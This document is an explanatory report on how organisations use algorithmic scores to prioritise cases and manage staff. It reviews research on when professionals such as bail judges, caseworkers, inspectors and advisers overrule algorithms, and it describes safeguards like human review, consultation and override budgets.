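# Governing algorithms in professional work: how institutions protect human judgement and employee wellbeing

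## What is algorithmic prioritisation, and whom does it affect at work?

Algorithmic prioritisation means using a computed score or rule to decide which cases, people or tasks an organisation deals with first, or at all. The method can be anything from a points table to a machine-learning model. Emergency departments use it to sort patients, and child-welfare agencies use it to choose which reports of abuse to investigate. Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, describe how homelessness services in North America score clients' vulnerability before offering housing support, and how schools there score pupils' risk of dropping out before offering academic help.

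Most of these systems are decision-support tools, which give a score or recommendation to the person making the decision. That person has discretion, the authority to decide a case on their own judgement within the rules. Employers also apply similar techniques to their own staff. This is called algorithmic management, the use of software, with or without AI, to automate managers' tasks such as assigning, monitoring and evaluating work. The rights, rules and duties that govern all this software aim to keep professional judgement in the decisions that need it and to protect the people who work under the software.

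### From a score to a decision

A score has no effect until somebody attaches a consequence to it. An organisation gathers data, usually records it already holds, and a model uses them to predict an event, such as a return to hospital. A threshold or a ranking converts the prediction into a priority. The organisation then acts on as many cases as its supply of beds, visits or investigators allows. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, insist on separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. This matters because mistakes can occur at any of the four stages, and a more accurate model reduces only those in prediction.

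*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes a statistical model used at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. For every child named in a report, the model calculated the risk that someone would report the child again and the risk that the authorities would remove the child from home. The call worker had the highest of these scores, the agency's past records and the caller's account when deciding whether to send the case for investigation. If the removal score reached 18, the software labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in", but the worker could still close it with a supervisor's approval.

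With a threshold like that one, the standard stays the same and the workload grows in a bad week, because more families reach 18. If staff instead take a fixed number of cases from the top of a ranking, the standard rises in a busy week, and a family that would have had a visit in a quiet week may get none.

In an invented example, a family-support office has ten new referrals, A to J, and three appointments. Its software estimates each family's chance of a serious crisis in the next six months: 40% for A, 30% for B, 24% for C, 22% for D, 18% for E, 12% for F, and less than 10% for the other four. By rank, the appointments would go to A, B and C. C's estimate rests largely on a violent partner, but the caseworker has just learned by phone that the partner moved abroad last week. F's estimate is low because the family is new to the area and the database holds almost nothing about them. However,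 the nurse who referred them described a child losing weight. The caseworker therefore gives C's appointment to F.

Giving family C's appointment to family F is an override, a decision by a person that departs from the algorithm's recommendation or ranking. It rests on private information, meaning relevant facts that the professional has and the algorithm lacks. Whether the override is a good one depends on how often such knowledge proves right. Suppose an appointment halves the chance of a crisis. On the software's figures, 100 appointments prevent 12 crises among families like C and 6 among families like F, so the swap prevents 6 fewer. If the caseworker is right, and the true chances of a crisis are nearer 6% for C and 30% for F, the same appointments prevent 3 crises among families like C and 15 among families like F, so the swap prevents 12 more. On these figures, the caseworker needs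 to be right more than one time in three. A colleague who makes the same swap on hunches that prove right one time in five does harm on average, even with good intentions.

Because appointments in the example are scarce, D, two points behind C, gets nothing on either list, and every override moves somebody else down. Moon and Guha formalise this for a service that works through ranked groups until its budget runs out. If there are B places and higher-ranked groups have taken A of them, each of the n people in the next group has a chance of (B − A)/n, up to a maximum of 1. Once the places run out, everyone in the groups below has no chance. If the ten referrals were split into a high band of four and a lower band of six, three appointments would give each high-band family a 3 in 4 chance and the lower band none. Five appointments would give each lower-band family a 1 in 6 chance, which would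 drop to zero if one more high-risk family arrived.

Moon and Guha compare this with a weighted rule, which reserves a share of the budget for each group. If the office reserved two of its three appointments for the high band and one for the lower, the chances would be 1 in 2 and 1 in 6. The model's predictions are the same under both rules, and someone in the organisation chose which rule to use as a matter of policy. *The Accuracy Trap* (2026) shows mathematically that, when places are very scarce, modest gains in a ranking's precision widen the gaps between groups exponentially, because only people at the extreme end of the scores get anything. A noisier ranking leaves people with less extreme scores some chance. Both papers use models of allocation rather than an agency's records, so they identify a risk but do not measure how often it occurs.

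Scarce resources also affect how people use algorithmic scores. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that decision-makers at the limit of their capacity respond less to recommendations because they lack the resources to act on them. It describes the wider evidence as mixed, however, because people in other under-resourced settings rely too heavily on the algorithm to save themselves the effort of deciding independently.

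### Professionals with a tool, and employees under one

Prioritisation software affects people at work in two ways. Some tools are meant to guide professionals' judgement about a patient, client or applicant, while others assign, pace or score employees' own work. A bad decision mainly harms the patient, client or applicant in the first case, and the employee in the second, through an unreasonable target or an unfair rating.

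Rani, Pesole and González Vázquez (2024), in *Algorithmic Management practices in regular workplaces*, studied hospitals and clinics in France, Italy, India and South Africa. At one French hospital, software helped emergency department staff separate urgent from non-urgent patients on arrival, and the staff chose whether to use it. At another, software forecast the number of emergency patients and proposed work schedules based on the forecast. A private hospital in South Africa graded surgeons by efficiency and paid the most efficient a higher fee per patient, while managers closely monitored the nurses. In an Indian hospital chain, a dashboard gave senior managers live data on the performance of about 3,000 doctors, who could not see their own figures and did not know that the company was collecting them.

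On a single shift, a nurse can both act on an algorithm's output and be scheduled by one. The review *Data Analytics and Administrative Decision-Making in Nursing Management* covers an alert system at 21 Kaiser Permanente hospitals in California, which used 99 variables to warn staff that a patient might be deteriorating, and a Korean hospital's system for classifying patients and scheduling their nurses. *Development and clinical application of an Intelligent Operating Room Scheduling System* describes a program that also scores nurses' performance each month, giving 40% of the weight to the number of operations a nurse took part in, 30% to attendance and 30% to working within the assigned subspecialty. Adjusting the result by hand requires the department head's approval. However, *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) notes that ward managers still often draw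 up rosters manually, with the help of planning tools.

Sometimes one program organises patients' care and assigns doctors' work in the same step. At an Indian addiction clinic in the study by Rani and colleagues, an algorithm matched patients with doctors by language, type of visit and each doctor's existing workload.

Software introduced to inform a professional's decisions can end up setting the professional's tasks, as child-welfare caseworkers have described. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) followed the life of a case in Wisconsin and found algorithms at several points, from the first hotline call to an assessment of a foster child's risk of being trafficked. In interviews for *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021), caseworkers complained that CANS, a tool that scores a child's needs, had made them "data brokers" who collected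 information so that the algorithm could decide. Many saw manipulating the inputs as the only discretion they had left. These are the views of staff at a child-welfare agency, not a measure of the tool's accuracy.

### The case for efficiency and the case for judgement

The arguments for using scores include speed and consistency. A model applies the same weights to the last referral on Friday as to the first on Monday, which tired people do not. Because its developers fit it to thousands of past cases, it can also pick up combinations of facts that no single caseworker sees often enough to learn from, so its predictions may be better on average. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (OECD, 2025) similarly argues that management software can raise productivity and make decisions more consistent and objective.

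In *Algorithmic Management in the Healthcare Sector*, Bisaschi, Calderoni and colleagues (2025) found from case studies of French hospitals that algorithmic tools had shortened emergency-room waits and improved coordination between services. Rani and colleagues report that a predictive tool reduced the time emergency doctors at one French hospital spent looking for free beds, which had been about two and a half hours a day. Many French hospital workers also told them that the technology was "silent" and had not changed their routines. Case studies of this kind cannot separate the software's effect from that of other changes in the hospital.

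The argument for professional judgement holds even if the algorithm forecasts better. Professionals may have information that the algorithm lacks, and the family with the missing records is a typical case. They are also answerable for several outcomes, while a score usually predicts only one. Allegheny's model predicted whether the authorities would remove a child from home, which is only a proxy for harm to the child. The problem was worse with CANS because agencies used the score to set foster parents' pay. One supervisor said that when good foster care reduced a child's needs, the payment fell. The family at highest risk is also not always the one that an appointment would help most.

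Responsibility also matters, because a person who turns a family away can be asked for a reason, listen to the reply and change the decision. People who value this would want a person in charge of some decisions even if that person predicted slightly less accurately than an algorithm. For them, the main disagreement is over how much accuracy to give up. Experiments can measure the loss of accuracy but can't settle how much is acceptable.

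Two habits make it harder to combine the strengths of people and software. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when available evidence shows it is wrong. For example, a caseworker may hear that the child is losing weight and still book C because C ranks higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes evidence of this bias in aviation with older automation and in medical diagnosis with AI, and says its strength varies with the task, the interface and who is held accountable. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice after seeing it err, even when it outperforms people. A caseworker who saw the software misjudge one family last month, for instance, may have ignored its generally better rankings ever since.

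*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on collaboration between people and AI, places automation bias at one end of a scale and considers it often more dangerous than the opposite extreme. Better software may not fix the problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a comparison of US military cadets with the general public, cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Staff may therefore be least ready to catch errors made by the most accurate tool. Counting overrides is not enough to detect this, because a low count could mean either that the tool is excellent or that staff have stopped checking it.

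### How common the tools are

The best cross-country figures on management software come from the OECD's employer survey. The polling firm Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms between June and August 2024, as Stan (2026), in *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance*, reports, and the managers answered for workplaces of 20 or more people. The survey asked about 15 uses, grouped into instructing workers (allocating shifts, for example), monitoring them (tracking the speed of work) and evaluating them (setting targets). An OECD policy brief on the results gives these shares of firms with at least one tool:

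| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain (average) | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

Within Europe, the totals were 81% in France, 78% in both Germany and Spain, and 76% in Italy. US and European firms differed more in how many tools they had and what they did with them. More than three-quarters of US managers reported ten or more of the 15 uses, while European firms typically had three to five. Software was used to sanction poor performance in 67% of US firms, compared with 4% of firms in the four European countries.

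These numbers are high partly because the definition is wide. It includes software that collects data about workers without processing it, and many of the tools contain no AI. The Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, a newer survey in the EU's regular polling, covered a different population and found a lower figure. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies used AI or algorithmic management. Only 2% of decisions were fully automated, and 49% of companies did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) adds that 36% of the companies using these systems monitored performance with them and 30% used them for logistics, planning and scheduling.

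In the OECD survey, 60% of managers thought the tools had improved their own decisions, which they attributed to more information, greater speed and more autonomy to decide. The survey did not assess the decisions themselves or include the workers affected by them. Nearly two-thirds of the managers using the tools also had at least one concern. The most common was unclear accountability when a decision is wrong (28%), followed by logic that is hard to follow and weak protection of workers' physical and mental health (27% each).

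Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard. Guidelines were the most common, followed by consultation with workers, which was reported at almost two-thirds of firms. The OECD concedes that nobody yet knows enough about how well such measures work.

### The mechanisms and their purposes

Proposals for stronger safeguards are now on the table in Europe. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, want the EU's planned Quality Jobs Act to require risk assessments and independent human review, to prohibit intrusive surveillance, to extend collective bargaining to the design of systems, and to hold employers responsible for software they buy from others. Together with the arrangements that organisations make for their own professionals, the main mechanisms are these:

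- A right to overrule lets a professional act on private information, so that a ranking does not settle a case whose decisive facts are missing from the data.
- Rules on who decides which cases reserve some for people and leave others to the algorithm, to prevent both blind acceptance and overrides that make things worse.
- Human review, a required check by a person of an algorithm's output before or after it takes effect, is supposed to stop errors from reaching the person concerned, or to reverse them.
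- Limits on monitoring and pace should keep employers from using constant measurement to push work beyond what is healthy or to intrude on private life.
- Consultation gives staff a voice before a system is installed, often through a works council, an elected body of employees with legal rights to be informed, consulted or, on some matters, to approve. Co-determination is stronger: a legal right of employee representatives to approve or block certain management decisions. Both are meant to prevent managers from imposing a design whose faults the staff could have pointed out.
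- An impact assessment, a documented study of a system's likely harms and benefits made before or during its use, should bring out harms that no single case reveals. Liability rules should prevent the employer, the software vendor and the member of staff from each passing the blame to another.

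## Do professionals overrule algorithms in the right cases?

A right to overrule helps only if professionals use it in the right cases. The caseworker who gave family C's appointment to family F had to be right more than one time in three for such overrides to help on average. More generally, suppose an override gains G when the professional is right and loses L when wrong. Overriding helps on average if the professional is right more often than L/(G + L), which is half the time when G and L are equal.

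A professional can be right to override an algorithm even without private information, if the override serves a legitimate aim that the score leaves out. An inspector who skips the restaurant at the top of a list to visit three closer ones may find more violations by the end of the day. A judge who gives a 19-year-old a short sentence despite a high risk score may think that youth makes the offence less blameworthy. But the freedom to override also lets fatigue, prejudice and overconfidence influence decisions, and only evidence from real decisions can show which effect is larger.

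Most of that evidence concerns simple tools, such as points tables and regression models, and decisions from before 2023.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

Overrides are hard to check against results. In a US bail decision, for example, a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Only people who are released can miss a court date or commit a new offence, so there is no record of what the people held in jail would have done if released.

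In an invented example, a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of the 80 get into trouble, a rate of 15%. An algorithm that also had to release 80 people would have chosen 70 of the same ones, 9 of whom got into trouble, plus 10 whom the judge detained. If none of those 10 would have got into trouble, the algorithm's rate would have been 9 in 80, or about 11%, and the judge's overrides did harm. If all 10 would have, its rate would have been 19 in 80, or about 24%, and the overrides did a lot of good. The behaviour of released defendants with similar scores can't settle which is closer to the truth, because the judge may have detained the 10 for a good reason that the score missed.

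Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found a way around this problem. They first separated skill from strictness. A judge who simply wants to detain more people than the tool's designers did will override it often, even while agreeing with its ranking of who is riskiest. The researchers therefore compared each judge's misconduct rate, M(judge), with the rate the algorithm would have produced if it had released the same share of defendants, M(algorithm). The value of the judge's discretion is the difference:

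ΔM = M(judge) − M(algorithm at the judge's release rate)

A positive figure means the judge's overrides made decisions less accurate. A judge who is stricter than the tool but ranks defendants in the same order gets zero.

To estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate, the researchers used the court's shift system, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of people. Some judges release almost everyone whose score is below a given cut-off, so almost every outcome in that group is visible for those judges. The researchers plotted all the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates, drew a line through the points and read off its value at 100% release. That value estimates what would happen if the court released everyone below the cut-off, as an algorithm with that cut-off would do. Without this step, the share of judges doing worse than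 the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%, depending on what is assumed about the detained defendants.

### Bail judges against a points table

Angelova and colleagues applied the method to 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The tool added up points for factors such as age, criminal record and current charges, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

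On average, these overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. When they overrode the algorithm, about 90% of the judges did worse than it and about 10% did better. Both figures also appear in the abstract of the journal version by Angelova and colleagues.

They also estimated that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random. This is the least secure result, because it ranged from 41% to 92% under other ways of drawing the line and fell to 8% when the researchers counted only release without money bail. Many of the judges' apparent errors may therefore have been wrong guesses about who could afford to pay. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm was more stable, at 85% or higher in all these checks.

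The judges chose so poorly that, by the researchers' estimates, the people they released were riskier than defendants as a whole. The misconduct rate was 15.9% among those released and would have been 14.7% if the court had released everyone. Releasing everyone would still have led to more incidents in total, roughly 15 per 100 defendants instead of 13, because more people would have been free.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others. Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict who they were, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among them. Better and weaker judges released defendants at nearly the same rates at each level of risk and gave similar weight to the recorded facts. They seem to have differed in how they used information outside the record, such as a defence lawyer's account of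 someone's ties to the community. The researchers built a model that predicted judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges did better than this model of their own behaviour, so the additional information helped them. The weaker judges did worse than the model of theirs, so their extra impressions were mostly noise.

Some of that noise came from judges' reactions to earlier, unrelated cases. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, the weaker judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants. The better judges were largely unaffected by such cases. The differences between judges also lasted, as a judge's performance in the first half of the period helped predict performance in the second.

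### Restaurant inspectors and doctors' queues

*Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024) evaluated a pilot in a city inspections department. An early draft, *How Does Compliance Affect the Returns to Algorithms?* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2019), identifies the city as Boston. For eight weeks in 2016, inspectors received lists of restaurants selected in three ways and mixed in random order. Some were the inspectors' own choices, some came from a simple ranking by the average number of violations at past inspections, and the rest came from a machine-learning model that used past violations and data from the review site Yelp. The city asked inspectors to work down the list but left the final choice to them.

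*Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms*, a later draft by Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, gives the detailed results. Each violation counted for one, two or five points, depending on its severity. The table covers restaurants that only one of the three methods ranked in its top 20.

| Ranked highly only by | Restaurants | Share visited | Average violation points when visited |
|---|---|---|---|
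| Inspectors | 293 | 58% | 6.8 |
| Simple average | 97 | 29% | 11.7 |
| Machine-learning model | 108 | 27% | 11.8 |

Inspectors were half as likely to visit places the algorithms chose as places they chose themselves, although the algorithms' choices had far more violations. Places chosen using the sophisticated model had hardly more violations than those chosen using the simple average, but there were too few inspections to rule out a sizeable difference.

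Unobserved outcomes are a problem here too, because nobody knows how clean the unvisited restaurants were. If inspectors had picked only the most suspicious places from the algorithms' lists, the table would make the algorithms look better than they were. Glaeser and colleagues checked for this and found that the visited restaurants held similar positions on each list. That makes the bias less likely, but inspectors visited only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so the gain from full compliance could be smaller than the table implies.

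Professionals who reorder their work can slow themselves down, even when they know the work well. In *Discretionary Task Ordering* (2018), Ibanez and colleagues studied 2.4 million radiological diagnoses by doctors who could depart from the order of their queues. The doctors tended to group similar scans and to bring forward those they expected to finish quickly. Using the random assignment of scans to queues, the researchers found that these departures slowed doctors overall. Grouping raised productivity when similar scans happened to arrive together, but lowered it when doctors searched for similar scans, because choosing took time. The doctors were overruling the order of a queue rather than a prediction about patients. The study measured speed, so it does not show whether reordering helped or harmed patients.

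Angelova and colleagues cite a similar result in hiring. A 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li found that managers who more often overrode a predictive test's recommendations ended up with worse hires.

### Tools that changed courts less than expected

Professionals can also reduce a tool's effect without anyone knowing whether they were right to do so. Kentucky's bail reform is a well-studied example. The state already used a points checklist to rate defendants as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that judges require no money bail from defendants rated low or moderate risk. Judges could override this default by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

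In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) compared cases that received the new recommendation with high-risk cases that did not. The law increased decisions not to require money bail by about 50% for low- and moderate-risk defendants. After allowing for judges who had previously ignored the ratings, Albright attributes a 30–40% increase in borderline cases to the recommendation itself.

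Many judges still overruled the default. McKay (2025) reports in *Who decides?* that, just before the law, judges had required no money in only 32% of low- and moderate-risk cases. A 50% increase would bring that figure to 48%, leaving about half of these defendants with bail to pay. In a presentation of the research, Albright reports that judges departed from the lenient recommendation more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score.

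The recommendation gave most judges no new information about risk, since they already had the ratings. Albright's explanation is that it protected them from blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can point to the legislature. McKay explains that others can see only the lenient mistakes, because nobody finds out whether a detained person would have behaved well. This would lead a cautious judge to overrule the tool in favour of detention even when the tool is right.

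Fear of blame can also make judges follow a tool more closely. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely just before the vote to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates barely changed.

Albright's study and the election study show that people overrule or obey algorithms for reasons unrelated to what they know about a case, so the number of overrides is a poor measure of how much private information they have. Neither study measures how often individual overrides were right.

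The American Constitution Society (2018) examined reforms in Kentucky and Virginia and found that neither had much effect on incarceration. This is compatible with Albright's result, which concerns the bail terms judges set, not the number of people in jail. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) summarises research by Stevenson and Doleac on Virginia's use of risk scores in sentencing. Higher scores led judges to give longer sentences, and lower scores led them to give shorter ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants with high scores and used the scores less over time. The improvement in public safety that the designers expected did not appear.

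Lee and colleagues also describe a randomised trial by Imai and colleagues of the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial risk score that adds up points for nine factors. Giving judges the score had little overall effect on their decisions or on the later behaviour of the people arrested. The trial tested the value of showing judges the score, so it cannot show whether the score alone would have done better.

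### Child protection: judgement as a correction

The most encouraging evidence for professional judgement comes from the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, where a technical fault made the software show some workers incorrect risk scores for a time. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* reports that workers were less likely to follow the incorrect scores than the correct ones, even where departing from the recommendation needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had not been told which scores were wrong, so they must have relied on other information, presumably the caller's account and the family's records.

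This is good evidence that experienced staff can notice a faulty score. It does not show that they are also right to override correctly calculated scores, and Angelova and colleagues point out that the study could not measure the effect on the accuracy of decisions.

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared the hotline workers' decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. According to Lee and colleagues, the workers' judgement narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children sent for investigation from 20% to 9%. GroupLens' post of the same name (2022) gives the example of one worker who searched criminal and medical records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, and considered a prison term from ten years earlier irrelevant.

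Other research suggests that the algorithm itself may have reduced racial disparities. *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2023) found that disparities in Allegheny's screening decisions fell after the tool was introduced. The later version, Rittenhouse (2026), reports that disparities in removals from home also fell, and its analysis of errors suggests that both Black and white children benefited. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan had helped develop the tool, so independent confirmation would be useful.

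Both findings can be true because they rest on different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared workers using the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse and colleagues compared workers using the tool with workers before they had it. Together, the findings suggest that workers with the tool produced smaller racial gaps than either would have alone. *Better Together?* (2025), a field experiment in child protection, supports Rittenhouse and colleagues' finding. Giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations of children with low scores. One possible reason is that a low score replaced a stereotype the worker might otherwise have used to fill in missing information.

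However, the gap would also shrink if workers closed cases that needed investigation or opened cases that did not, so a narrower gap does not prove that decisions were better. Ruling this out requires knowing what happened to the children, which is hard to observe in families that nobody visits.

Staff also differ in how much they use the score. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) finds that hotline workers who had made screening decisions before the tool was introduced followed it less closely than newer colleagues. The experienced workers also sent more reports for investigation at the same level of risk. The newer workers may have had less knowledge to draw on when challenging the score, or fewer habits from working without it.

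### Advisers and admissions officers

At Georgia State University, an early-warning system predicted which students were at academic risk, and advisers chose what to do in each meeting, such as correcting a student's schedule or suggesting career counselling. In an earlier randomised trial of the programme, with 1,037 students who entered in 2016, the treated group's grade averages were 0.16 points higher after four years and its graduation rate was 7% higher after six. In *Discretion in the Loop*, Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the advisers' work relied on information that the algorithm did not have.

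The researchers used advisers' logs of 5,269 meetings to compare students who looked alike in the administrative data. If advisers chose an action using only those data, whether a student received it should be unrelated to how that student later did compared with similar students. A relationship would mean the advisers might have been responding to something else. The researchers found one for five types of action, and they estimate that advisers had plausibly used outside knowledge to target about two in three of their actions. Notes from the meetings mention money problems, personal circumstances and career plans.

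Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient to show expert targeting. An action given to students at random would also pass if it worked, because the students who received it would do better. Schechtman and colleagues prove that this kind of data cannot identify expert targeting on its own. They also lacked the risk scores that the advisers had seen, so they could not examine actual overrides. Georgia State was the only one of the trial's eleven institutions with significant benefits, so the quality of its advisers is an attractive explanation, but not the only one.

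Lee and colleagues ran an experiment at a selective US university in its 2021–22 admissions cycle, with 19,545 applications. They trained two models of similar accuracy to predict admission from past decisions, using slightly different years of data. Each model scored every applicant from 1 to 10, and the two scores differed for 73% of applicants. The researchers randomly chose which of each applicant's scores the admissions officers saw. If officers relied heavily on the score, applicants whose higher score was shown should have been admitted more often.

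Showing the higher score raised the chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points, which could be random variation. But the data are also compatible with an increase of about one percentage point, which would be a large advantage because only about 4% of these applicants were admitted.

Officers may have compensated for the arbitrary differences between the models by weighing essays and references, or they may have paid little attention to either model's score. Lee and colleagues conclude that the scores were meaningful inputs because admission rates rose with the displayed score. But the models were trained to predict admissions decisions, so the same pattern would appear even if no officer had looked at the scores. The experiment is good evidence that a quirk in the model did not decide many applicants' outcomes. It does not show whether the officers chose the right students,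 a question Lee and colleagues designed it to avoid because admissions have no single correct answer.

### Were they pursuing other aims?

Defenders of professional judgement can object that the unfavourable studies used too narrow a standard, because a judge or inspector may accept a less accurate prediction to serve another important goal. The inspection and bail researchers both tested this objection.

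The inspectors' most common reason for overruling the algorithms was that the algorithms ignored travel distance. Yet Glaeser and colleagues found that inspectors often passed over an algorithm's choice that was closer than the restaurant they visited next. The restaurants inspectors chose themselves had gone an average of 181 days since their last inspection, compared with 165 and 153 for the two algorithms' choices, but the difference could be due to chance. The inspectors did not find more serious violations or focus on more popular restaurants. They seem to have trusted rules of thumb, such as the belief that older restaurants are dirtier.

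The final version by Kim and colleagues is slightly less critical of the inspectors. It accepts that they departed from the rankings partly to serve the department's other aims, but finds that they did not substantially improve results on those aims overall. One possible aim, fairness to immigrant owners, remains untested. The 2019 draft notes that the algorithms were more likely to select restaurants serving ethnic cuisine, and that some inspection departments are sensitive to this. An inspector who thought the list unfair to immigrant owners would have had a reason to depart from it, but a count of violations would show only that the inspector had found fewer of them. The draft does not conclude that the inspectors decided badly.

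The objection has less force for the bail judges, because the law in their city allowed them to consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or commit a new offence. Angelova and colleagues still checked whether the weaker judges were sacrificing accuracy for racial fairness, by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk. About a third of judges produced smaller disparities than the algorithm, and these judges tended to be more accurate. Performance was also similar across defendants' age, race, education and type of charge.

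Some judges may have cared mostly about violent crime and accepted more missed court dates. Judges who did badly overall also tended to do badly on violent offences, but the link was much weaker than for new arrests in general. Violent offences occurred in only about 2% of cases, so the data provide little evidence about judges who mainly wanted to prevent them.

Sentencing and admissions involve more than prediction. A sentencing judge may legitimately weigh blame and rehabilitation as well as risk, and a university is choosing a whole class, not just ranking applicants. When Virginia's judges were lenient with young defendants who had high risk scores, they may have misjudged the risk, or they may have made a better decision by taking youth into account. Data on reoffending cannot show which without a prior judgement about how much youth should count.

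### What may separate good overrides from bad

The favourable and unfavourable studies differ partly because they measured different things. In the bail and inspection studies, researchers compared the results of professionals' decisions with estimates of what the algorithm would have achieved. The studies in Allegheny County, at Georgia State and in admissions looked at whether staff resisted faulty scores, narrowed racial gaps, used outside knowledge or ignored arbitrary differences. Those are signs of good judgement, but they do not show that overriding the algorithm led to better outcomes than following it would have. The evidence against routine overriding is therefore more direct, although it comes from fewer kinds of work.

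The amount of information that professionals have and the algorithm lacks probably matters too. Georgia State's advisers averaged about ten meetings with each student, in which they could learn about a lost job or a sick parent, whereas a bail hearing lasts minutes. Restaurant inspectors changed neighbourhoods every two years, and much of what they knew about a restaurant's past was already in the department's records. Still, managers interviewed by Glaeser and colleagues could name useful facts that a model might miss, such as the start of the baseball season for restaurants near a stadium. The best 10% of bail judges found useful information even in a short hearing, but access to private information doesn't guarantee that a professional will use it well.

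Poor feedback may explain why experience did not help the judges. They learn when a released defendant commits a crime, but not when a detained one would have come back to court, so experience can strengthen a mistaken habit. The radiologists could see how long their work took, and Ibanez and colleagues found that doctors lost less time by departing from the queue as they gained experience. The comparison is only suggestive, since the two jobs differ in many other ways. Child-welfare screeners also get poor feedback on the families they turn away, yet they noticed the faulty scores.

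Professionals have less to correct when the tool is better. Scepticism was clearly useful when Allegheny's software showed wrong scores. The bail researchers estimated that replacing the city's points table with a more sophisticated machine-learning model would have reduced misconduct by a further 0.4 percentage points, and that 95% of judges would have done worse than the model. As tools improve, professionals need better information that the tool lacks to justify the same number of overrides.

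Language models could change this balance further because they can read the case notes and letters that older tools ignored. Some information that is now private would become part of the tool's input if somebody writes it down, but what a caseworker notices in a parent's voice would remain private. The tools in the studies above gave a score, a ranking or a recommendation to release, so those studies' findings do not apply directly to language models. Research on newer uses of AI at work has begun. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* describes a 2025 field experiment by Krakowski and colleagues with the sales force of a multinational drug company, which tested whether AI support should suit each person's way of thinking.

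Overrides of a language model will also be harder to evaluate. Angelova and colleagues could compare judges with an algorithm at the same release rate because both were choosing whom to release. If a model drafts an assessment and a social worker rewrites two sentences, there may be no clear point at which one decision replaced another. Researchers would need the draft the social worker first saw, the final version and the later outcome for the family.

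## How can an organisation decide when professional judgement should prevail?

An organisation whose staff overrule an algorithm in the wrong cases can change its rules in two ways. It can leave professionals in charge of every case but regulate overrides. For example, it can cap their number, require a supervisor's approval or a written reason, show staff how past overrides turned out, or give more freedom to people with a good record. Or it can divide cases between the algorithm and professionals, so that the algorithm settles or ranks some and professionals judge the rest.

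Override rules depend on professionals knowing which of their disagreements with the algorithm are worth acting on. With routing, professionals have less to decide in each case, because the organisation decides beforehand which kinds of case need a person. But a case can be misrouted, and then it may not reach anyone with the relevant knowledge.

### Rationing overrides

Overrides can be scarce even where no rule limits them. A caseworker who moves a family into better housing than the policy recommends uses a place that another family might need more next week. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models this as a budget of K overrides to use over T periods.

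In each period, two households compete for one place. The default policy gives it to the household that is worse off, although the other might benefit more. If the other would benefit more, an override produces a gain, Δ, equal to the difference between their benefits. With probability p, the default is the better choice and there is nothing to gain. The caseworker sees the current gain but not later gains.

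Let W(τ, k) be the extra benefit that the caseworker can expect with τ periods and k overrides left, compared with always following the default. It is zero when either the periods or the overrides run out. Otherwise:

W(τ, k) = p · W(τ − 1, k) + (1 − p) · E[max{W(τ − 1, k), Δ + W(τ − 1, k − 1)}]

The first term covers periods in which there is nothing to gain, so the caseworker keeps the override. In the second, E means the average over possible gains, and the caseworker takes the better of saving the override and spending it. The best policy is therefore a threshold rule, which says to override when

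Δ ≥ W(τ − 1, k) − W(τ − 1, k − 1)

The right-hand side is the value of having one more override in the remaining periods. This value falls as the number of overrides left grows, so a caseworker with many left can justify using one for a smaller gain.

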